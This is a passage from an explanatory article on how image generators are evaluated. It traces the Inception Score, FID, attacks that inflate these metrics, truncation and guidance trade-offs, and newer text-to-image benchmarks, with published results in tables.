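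Starting from random pixels, the procedure scored 986.10 out of a possible 1,000. Cycling through the classes keeps the marginal distribution uniform as long as each image reaches its target, so almost all of the shortfall must come from the classifier's uncertainty about individual images. That uncertainty is equivalent to about 1.01 effective classes per image, compared with 3.9 for real ImageNet photographs, so the classifier is much more certain about the altered noise than about the photographs.

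Barratt and Sharma then altered images from a WGAN trained on CIFAR-10 to raise their Inception Score. The altered images scored about 900, roughly 80 times the score of real CIFAR-10 photographs, but looked no more natural than the original WGAN images.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, ran a similar experiment with random target classes and 100 steps of ordinary gradient descent. Their noise images scored 94.87 at CIFAR-10's resolution, about eight times the 11.54 scored by real CIFAR-10 photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, the noise scored 136.82, well below the 250.74 scored by real ImageNet photographs, so getting close to 1,000 evidently depends on the details of the optimisation.

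Alfarra and colleagues also lowered the scores of real photographs. They changed each colour value by at most 0.01, too little for people to notice, and pushed each image away from the class to which the network currently assigned the highest probability. The score fell from 250.74 to 2.88 on ImageNet and from 11.54 to 2.50 on CIFAR-10. The score can therefore change greatly even when the images look the same to people.

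FID has the same weakness. Alfarra and colleagues used a similar method to make noise images with an FID of 1.05 against ImageNet, a value that would normally indicate an excellent generator.

### Classifiers that are harder to fool

Raising a classifier's confidence can produce recognisable pictures if the classifier has learned to resist small changes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss *L*(*x*, *y*) over labelled images. Robust training minimises

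$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

where Δ is a set of changes too small to notice. At each step, the training procedure looks for the small change that does the most damage to the classifier's answer, then adjusts the classifier to withstand it. Afterwards, tiny changes to the pixels no longer shift the probabilities much, so raising them takes visible features such as fur or stripes.

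Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to generate images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the real photographs, drew random starting images from it, and altered them to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. They describe the results as diverse and realistic.

Their ImageNet samples had an Inception Score of 259.0, above BigGAN's 233.1, but their FID was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. The 233.1 is for BigGAN's 256-pixel images, while *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* gives 7.4 for 128-pixel ones, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in FID. On CIFAR-10, their method had an Inception Score of only 7.5, against BigGAN's 9.22.

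Santurkar and colleagues say the ImageNet score was high because their samples were "essentially adversarial examples". Images that raise one classifier's confidence often raise another's too, so the gain carried over to the Inception network. The score therefore probably overstated the quality of these images, even though people could recognise what the images showed.

*BIGRoC* (2021) applies the same idea to the output of existing generators. It nudges each image towards a target class, much as Barratt and Sharma did with the WGAN's output, but it uses a robust classifier and reports better perceptual quality. The contrast suggests that much of the problem lies in the ordinary training of classifiers like the one the Inception Score uses.

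### Choosing models by their score

Barratt and Sharma extended the 2016 warning to indirect optimisation. Researchers often used the score to decide when to stop training, which settings to use or which network design to keep. The field also optimised for the score indirectly by promoting models that scored highly. Barratt and Sharma argued, without measuring the harm, that these practices would push generators towards adversarial examples. They expected the field-wide effect to matter only if it continued for a long time.

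Picking the best-scoring training run raises the score much less than following its gradient does. If the scores of training runs follow a bell curve, the best of 27 runs will be about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Each run also has its own training objective, such as fooling a discriminator, which discourages obviously unnatural images. Barratt and Sharma's pixel-editing procedure has no such objective.

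BigGAN's results are some evidence that optimising the Inception Score does not do serious harm. The model more than tripled the best ImageNet score at 128 pixels and cut the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. If the higher score had come mainly from images that exploited the classifier, the FID would probably not have improved so much. But FID relies on the same network as the Inception Score, so this is a fairly weak check.

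In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured published ImageNet generators with six networks, including Inception. For each network, they computed the same kind of distance as FID and divided it by the distance for real validation photographs. The average of the six ratios, called FDr⁶, is 1 for the real photographs and higher for images that are further from the training data.

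All 21 published generators in their main comparison had higher Inception Scores (256.7 to 318.8) than the real photographs (232.2). Yet the best FDr⁶ among these generators was 3.04, about three times the real photographs' value. An Inception Score above that of the real photographs therefore did not show that a generator had matched them.

Guidance also raises the score, so these figures can't show how much of the excess came from selection. They don't suggest that optimising the score made the images worse. A higher Inception Score is weakly associated with a better FDr⁶, with a rank correlation of about 0.34 calculated from the published figures.

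### Using the metric as a training loss

Yang and colleagues compare nearly a decade of work on lowering FID to an indirect form of gradient descent. They then used gradient descent to lower FID directly. This had been difficult because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles only about 1,000. Their method, FD-loss, keeps a running average of the features of recent images, uses that average to compute the distance, and sends gradients only through the current batch.

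They started with pMF-B, an existing generator that produces each image in a single step, and trained it further with features from one or more networks. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP by matching images to text.

| Features used for further training | Inception Score | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
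| Inception | 294.5 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 281.0 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 347.1 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 344.0 | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 399.4 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 307.5 | 0.89 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 307.8 | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features lowered the FID to less than half that of real photographs. The images looked better than the original generator's, but Yang and colleagues found better object structure in images from versions trained on features from newer networks, including some with much worse FIDs.

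The Inception Score rose in all seven of these runs, although none used it as a target. FDr⁶ also improved in all seven, whereas FID got worse in three. In this experiment, the Inception Score was a better guide than FID to whether further training had helped, but a poor guide to how close the images were to real ones. The SigLIP version scored 72% higher than the real photographs, although its FDr⁶ was nearly six times as high.

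The agreement broke down when Yang and colleagues optimised the Inception metrics aggressively. In early experiments, they optimised the Inception Score with a similar method. As a stress test, they also used a learning rate 100 times their default. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had clear artifacts and unnatural colours. Its FDr⁶ was 50.66, almost four times worse than the original generator's. Other early runs reached Inception Scores of 500 to 900 and FIDs of 0.9 to 2.1, but also produced poor images.

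The stress test supports the 2016 warning more directly than the earlier experiments, because it changed a generator's weights instead of editing finished images one by one. The very high learning rate may have caused some of the damage, so we can't attribute all of it to the choice of target. FID would not have revealed the problem either, since it improved from 3.31 to 2.09 while the images got worse.

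### Fréchet hacking

Other findings from 2026 concern FID and similar feature distances, not the Inception Score. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) coined the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that improves the target distance while the images or their distances under other networks get worse. In one experiment, they learned a single noise pattern and added it to every image from pMF-B. The noise was clearly visible, but it lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

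The problem also appeared during ordinary training with FD-loss. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, a generator's distance under the Inception network fell by 29.4%, while its distance under CLIP, a network that links images with text and was not used in the training, rose by 8.5%.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, started with a completely collapsed set of 4,096 copies of one image. They altered each copy slightly to bring the mean and covariance of the set's Inception features close to those of real images. The changes were invisible, but they lowered the FID to 11.2% of its original value.

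This attack works because FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features. The Inception Score uses neither, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But Barratt and Sharma's procedure could probably achieve something similar by altering copies of one picture so that the classifier assigns them to different classes.

### Better images from richer features

Optimising a feature distance can still improve images substantially. In a blind comparison by Yang and colleagues, 17 people cast 2,929 votes on grids of images. They preferred generators trained with SigLIP, Inception and MAE features to the original versions in all three families tested, but preferred real photographs to the strongest of these generators.

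A richer network alone doesn't prevent the problem. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator using only DINOv2. Its distance fell from 1.81 to 1.01, on a scale where real photographs score 1.00. The lizards it generated became hard to distinguish from photographs, but the typewriters still had implausible keys.

Feng and colleagues got better results by training with ten networks at once and giving more weight to those that still measured the largest distance between generated and real images. They started with a generator that Yang and colleagues had already improved. Its average distance over 14 networks fell from 2.05 to 1.30, and the average over the four networks left out of training fell from 1.98 to 1.54. But the distance under Inception rose from 0.67 to 1.27, so anyone looking only at Inception would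 have concluded that the generator had got worse.

PickScore, a model trained to predict human preferences, scored the new version higher in 71.2% of paired comparisons. This is encouraging, and Feng and colleagues used PickScore only for evaluation, so their generator was not trained directly to raise it. However, PickScore also scored the generated images higher than real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons. The human votes collected by Yang and colleagues are more convincing evidence that richer features help, although they apply to a different training method.

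Gao and colleagues blame Fréchet hacking on fixed networks, whose blind spots never change. They add a network that keeps learning during training. It is trained to increase the distance between real and generated images while the generator is trained to reduce it, as in a GAN. For one generator, this lowered the average distance under three networks not used in training from 5.46 with FD-loss alone to 3.20. Because the added network keeps changing, it can't replace the Inception network as a shared standard.

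## What replaced the score, and why is it still reported?

FID, introduced in 2017, overtook the Inception Score within a few years. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), which introduced ADM, called FID the "de facto standard metric" for leading work. Many papers on ImageNet generators still report the Inception Score alongside FID. This is useful because two generators can have the same FID for opposite reasons, and the Inception Score can usually distinguish them.

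### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues wanted a metric that compares generated images with real ones, which the Inception Score does not do. They used the same Inception network but recorded each image's features, the 2,048 numbers in the last pooling layer, instead of the class probabilities that the final layer computes from them.

They then calculated the mean *m* and covariance matrix *C* of these features for 50,000 generated images, and the corresponding *m*ᵣ and *C*ᵣ for the real training images. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. FID treats both sets of features as Gaussian distributions and measures the squared Fréchet distance between them:

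$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(C + C_r - 2(C\,C_r)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Tr means the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If the network had only one feature, the formula would reduce to

$$(m - m_r)^2 + (s - s_r)^2$$

where *s* and *s*ᵣ are the standard deviations of that feature. The distance is zero when the generated images have the same average and the same spread as the real ones. Too much variety raises it, and so does too little.

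This is why FID can detect lost variety within a class. The variance of a feature is the variance between the class averages plus the average variance inside the classes. Suppose the real images have a variance of 1 and half of it lies inside the classes. A generator that draws one typical picture per class has the right class averages but a variance of only 0.5, so its distance is (1 − 0.707)², or about 0.09. The same generator could get a perfect Inception Score. (FID doesn't detect copying either. A generator that replayed the whole training set would have an FID close to zero.)

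FID still depends on ImageNet's categories, because it compares the same 2,048 features that the classifier's final layer weights and sums to get each class's raw output. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, showed that matching the mix of top predicted classes in a generated set to the mix in the real set lowered the FID substantially without improving the images. FID worked better than the Inception Score on damaged faces, but a face generator can still improve its FID by matching ImageNet categories that have little to do with faces.

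### Truncation

BigGAN's developers found a way to trade variety for quality after training, called truncation. During training, each number in the generator's noise vector comes from a normal distribution. To truncate the noise, they pick a threshold and redraw any number further from zero than the threshold. A lower threshold keeps the numbers closer to zero, their most common value, and makes the images more typical of their class and more alike.

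*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* gives the results at four settings. These are for the original BigGAN, averaged over at least three training runs:

| Setting | FID, 128 pixels | IS, 128 pixels | FID, 256 pixels | IS, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 98.8 | 8.7 | 142.3 |
| Best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 | 7.7 | 178.0 |
| IS equal to that of validation photographs | 9.6 | 166.3 | 9.3 | 233.1 |
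| Highest IS | 25 | 206 | 25 | 291 |

At both resolutions, the Inception Score roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom, while FID improves slightly and then worsens about threefold. The headline score of 166.5 belongs to a deeper version of the model, which scored 124.5 without truncation and 253 at its maximum. Its developers considered matching the validation photographs' score a passable way to keep as much variety as possible while keeping objects recognisable.

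Truncation does not work with every GAN. Some of the larger models produced images with saturated colours when given noise unlike their training noise. Truncation worked with 16% of the models at first, and with 60% after the developers added a penalty that makes the generator respond more smoothly to its noise.

### Guidance

Diffusion models needed a different method, since reducing their noise only makes the pictures blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance. At each step of removing noise, it nudges the image in the direction that raises a classifier's probability for the requested class *c*. The images then follow, approximately,

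$$\tilde p(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^{w}$$

where *w* is the strength of the guidance. If the classifier gives one image 90% for the requested class and another 30%, guidance with *w* = 4 makes the first 3⁴, or 81, times more common relative to the second. It favours images that a classifier finds easy, which is also what the Inception Score rewards.

That resemblance raised a suspicion. Following a classifier's gradient is also how people make adversarial examples, so guidance might have been improving the metrics by fooling classifiers. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, tested this by removing the classifier. (Tim Salimans was also the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced the Inception Score.) They withheld the class label at random during training, so that one network learned to predict the noise in an image both with the label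 and without it. During generation they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x,c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

This moves the image towards whatever distinguishes the requested class from images in general. No step follows a classifier's gradient, yet the metrics behaved in the same way. For ImageNet at 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, Ho and Salimans report these scores (the last column is calculated from them):

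| Guidance strength *w* | FID | Inception Score | Effective classes per image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 | 2.4 |

FID is best at *w* = 0.3, where the Inception Score is close to the 166 for real validation photographs at this resolution. At *w* = 4, the Inception Score is two and a half times that of the photographs, but the FID is nearly nine times its best value. Ho and Salimans note that strongly guided images have saturated colours, and their samples of a single dog breed visibly lose variety as *w* rises. The same pattern appeared in the 64-pixel model, which had its best FID at *w* = 0.1 and its highest Inception Score at *w* = 4.

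### Why the score keeps climbing

The log of the Inception Score is *H(y)* − *H(y|x)*, the spread of classes over the whole set minus the average uncertainty about each image. A class-conditional generator draws whatever class the researcher requests. If the researcher requests all 1,000 classes equally often and the generator mostly obeys, the predicted classes are spread almost evenly whatever the setting. *H(y)* then stays near its maximum of log 1,000, and

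$$\mathrm{IS} \approx \frac{1000}{\text{effective number of classes per image}}$$

So for these generators, the score mostly measures how recognisable each image is. Raising the guidance from 0 to 4 cuts the classifier's uncertainty from the equivalent of about 12 classes per image to between two and three. A wider spread of classes alone couldn't explain the 5.1-fold rise in the score, because the unguided images would then have to cover fewer than 200 effective classes, even though the researchers requested 1,000.

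Neither entropy in the score measures variety within a class, so a generator can lose that variety without lowering its score. The BigGAN paper gives this as the reason that lowering the truncation threshold directly raises the score.

Guidance also pushes images away from the places where classes overlap. In Barratt and Sharma's example of two overlapping classes of numbers, the most common output for class 1 under guidance solves

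$$x = 1 + \frac{2w}{1+e^{x}}$$

Guidance with *w* = 4 moves the solution from 1 to about 1.97 and raises the classifier's confidence from 73% to 88%. The outputs are easier to classify because they have moved away from the centre of the real data.

The Inception Score doesn't always keep rising as truncation increases. BigGAN's developers also trained the model on 292 million photographs in 8,500 categories from JFT-300M, and scored the generated images with a classifier trained on JFT-300M. The score usually peaked at moderate truncation. The developers suspect that the variety within categories and the many photographs with several objects were partly responsible.

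Weak classifier guidance can lower the score. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided a model trained without class labels, its score fell from 39.7 to 32.9 at a guidance strength of 1, but rose to 95.4 at a strength of 10. At a strength of 1, the classifier gave the final images a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but they didn't look like that class.

### Why FID turns round

A small amount of truncation or guidance removes malformed images, whose features lie far from those of real photographs, so the mean and spread of the features move closer to the real ones. Once the worst images are gone, further guidance removes variety that real photographs have. For example, if a single feature had a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs and 1.3 in generated images, and the same mean in both, the distance would be 0.09. Guidance that lowered the generated standard deviation to 1 would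 reduce the distance to zero, but lowering it further to 0.5 would raise the distance to 0.25.

Precision and recall, two other feature-based metrics, separate these effects. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall in the region occupied by real ones. Recall is the share of real images whose features fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Dhariwal and Nichol measured both for ADM on ImageNet at 256 pixels:

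| Classifier guidance | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Strength 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Strength 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The unguided images are varied but often unconvincing, while the strongly guided ones are convincing but cover only half as much of the real data, as measured by recall. Their FIDs are fairly close, at 10.94 and 9.11, but their Inception Scores of 101 and 284 make the difference obvious.

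In Ho and Salimans's results, guidance strengths of 0.2 and 0.5 give nearly equal FIDs of 3.03 and 2.98, but Inception Scores of 132.5 and 208.0.

A rise in the Inception Score alone is just as ambiguous, because the score goes up whether a generator has improved or has only lost variety. When Dhariwal and Nichol generated a small image with ADM and enlarged it with a second diffusion model, the score rose from 101.0 to 127.5 and recall stayed at 0.63. Guidance raised the score more, to 186.7, but lowered recall to 0.52.

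Because of this trade-off, a single pair of FID and Inception Score values depends partly on the setting the researchers chose. Plotting FID against the Inception Score across the whole range of settings is fairer. When Dhariwal and Nichol did this, ADM with guidance had a better FID than the deeper BigGAN at every Inception Score. The comparison by precision and recall was less clear, since BigGAN could reach higher precision.

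### How papers report it now

Dhariwal and Nichol use FID to measure overall quality, precision or the Inception Score to measure fidelity, and recall to measure variety. They compare every model with the full ImageNet training set, because some earlier papers used subsets that nobody else could obtain. They recompute other models' scores with their own code whenever samples or weights are public.

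Other researchers soon checked their results against the same code. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) computed FID with both torch-fidelity and the Dhariwal and Nichol script, which gave 7.76 and 7.77 on ImageNet, and 2.95 and 3.0 on bedrooms. These differences are small, but the paper calls for a single procedure, which is sensible because records can differ by a few hundredths.

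Papers now usually include a table with columns for FID, Inception Score, precision and recall, based on 50,000 images per model. The Inception Score is less prominent in abstracts, though. BigGAN's abstract gave it before FID, while the abstract by Balmaseda and colleagues, who still follow the ADM protocol in October 2026, gives only FIDs. Some papers no longer report the Inception Score at all for class-conditional images. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026), which has a model plan an image's content before drawing it, reports only FID for its ImageNet results.

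### Scores above real photographs

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* collects results for many recent generators on ImageNet at 256 pixels. The table below shows six of them. DiT and SiT are diffusion models built from transformers. REPA and REPA-E add a training signal from a pretrained image network. The two RAE models generate images in the feature space of such a network. The figures for real photographs come from Yang and colleagues.

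| Generator | FID, unguided | IS, unguided | FID, guided | IS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 9.62 | 121.5 | 2.27 | 278.2 |
| SiT | 8.61 | 131.7 | 2.06 | 270.3 |
| REPA | 5.78 | 158.3 | 1.29 | 306.3 |
| REPA-E | 1.70 | 217.3 | 1.15 | 304.0 |
| RAE, standard transformer | 1.87 | 209.7 | 1.41 | 309.4 |
| RAE, wider final layers | 1.51 | 242.9 | 1.13 | 262.6 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | | |

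All six score above the photographs with guidance, but only one does without it, and by just 5%. Guidance therefore seems to account for most of the excess. (The original table has one large exception. VAR, which builds an image from coarse to fine, appears there with a score of 323.1 without guidance.)

A score of 304 means that the classifier is at most as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 3.3 classes per image, compared with about 4.3 for real validation photographs. A guided generator avoids many of the half-hidden animals and crowded frames that make real photographs harder to label, so its images can score higher than photographs without looking more realistic.

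Another possible reason is that the generators learned from the same photographs as the classifier. Those photographs score 377 at this resolution, so images that closely resemble them could also score above 232. The scores alone can't separate this effect from guidance.

High scores no longer come with as much loss of variety as they did in 2021. With strong guidance, ADM scored 284 but had a recall of only 0.32. Guided REPA-E scores 304 with a recall of 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.63 ADM had without guidance.

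Like the Inception Score, FID can now rate generated images above real ones. Yang and colleagues point out that many recent generators have an FID of about 1.5 or less, better than the 1.68 of real validation photographs, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones. Reporting both metrics doesn't solve this problem.

### When the two metrics disagree

The RAE model with wider final layers has the best guided FID in the table, 1.13, but the lowest guided Inception Score, 262.6. It uses AutoGuidance, which steers away from a weaker version of the generator instead of a version without class labels. This improved the FID by a quarter but raised the Inception Score by only 8%, whereas guidance nearly doubled the Inception Score for REPA. The type of guidance probably explains much of the disagreement between the two metrics.

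The two metrics also disagree on other models. The original table gives both for 16 guided generators, counting only the longest-trained version of each. Across all 16, the rank correlation between a better FID and a higher Inception Score is about 0.38. Among the ten with the best FIDs it is −0.65, so models with better FIDs tended to have lower Inception Scores, though ten models are too few to establish a general rule.

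Successive checkpoints of one model agree better. The same paper lists the wider RAE model, without guidance, at three stages of training:

| Metric | After 20 passes through the training data | After 80 passes | After 800 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.71 | 2.16 | 1.51 |
| Inception Score | 198.7 | 214.8 | 242.9 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

FID and the Inception Score rank the checkpoints in the same order, but precision ranks them in reverse. Dhariwal and Nichol treat precision and the Inception Score as alternative measures of fidelity, yet here one rose while the other fell. This may be because the early model generated typical images that fell within the region of real images but didn't always show a clear object.

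The Inception Score and FID can rank versions of the same generator differently. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, further training on SigLIP features gave the highest Inception Score but also the worst FID.

### What text-to-image researchers use instead

Researchers have largely stopped relying on either metric to evaluate modern text-to-image models. A user may ask for a chart, a game interface or a poster with a particular slogan. ImageNet's 1,000 categories don't cover most of these requests, and the Inception Score doesn't measure whether an image matches the request.

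*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) reviews alternatives to the Inception Score, which isn't among the metrics it lists. CLIPScore uses a network trained on captioned images to measure how well a picture matches its text. ImageReward and HPS predict which images people will prefer. Other methods use a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to grade the image. Public arenas collect users' votes between pairs of images and rank the models with chess-style ratings.

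Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues wrote 3,600 image generation and editing tasks for their own benchmark, ranging from artworks to screenshots. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction, how attractive it was, whether its content made sense and whether it had visible flaws. They also marked the objects and regions that lowered their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the images on the same four criteria.

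The automatic grades ordered up to 79% of pairs the same way as the human ratings, about as often as people agreed with one another. That makes such models useful for ranking generators, but Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that the models were still worse than people at identifying what was wrong with an image.

Some tasks have more specific tests. Researchers check whether a model can write legible text in an image by running software that reads the text and comparing its output with the text they requested. *Imagine Before You Draw* used this test on a collection of realistic scenes containing text. Adding its planning step to an existing model raised reading accuracy from 2.6% to 16.3%, while CLIPScore fell from 0.29 to 0.26.
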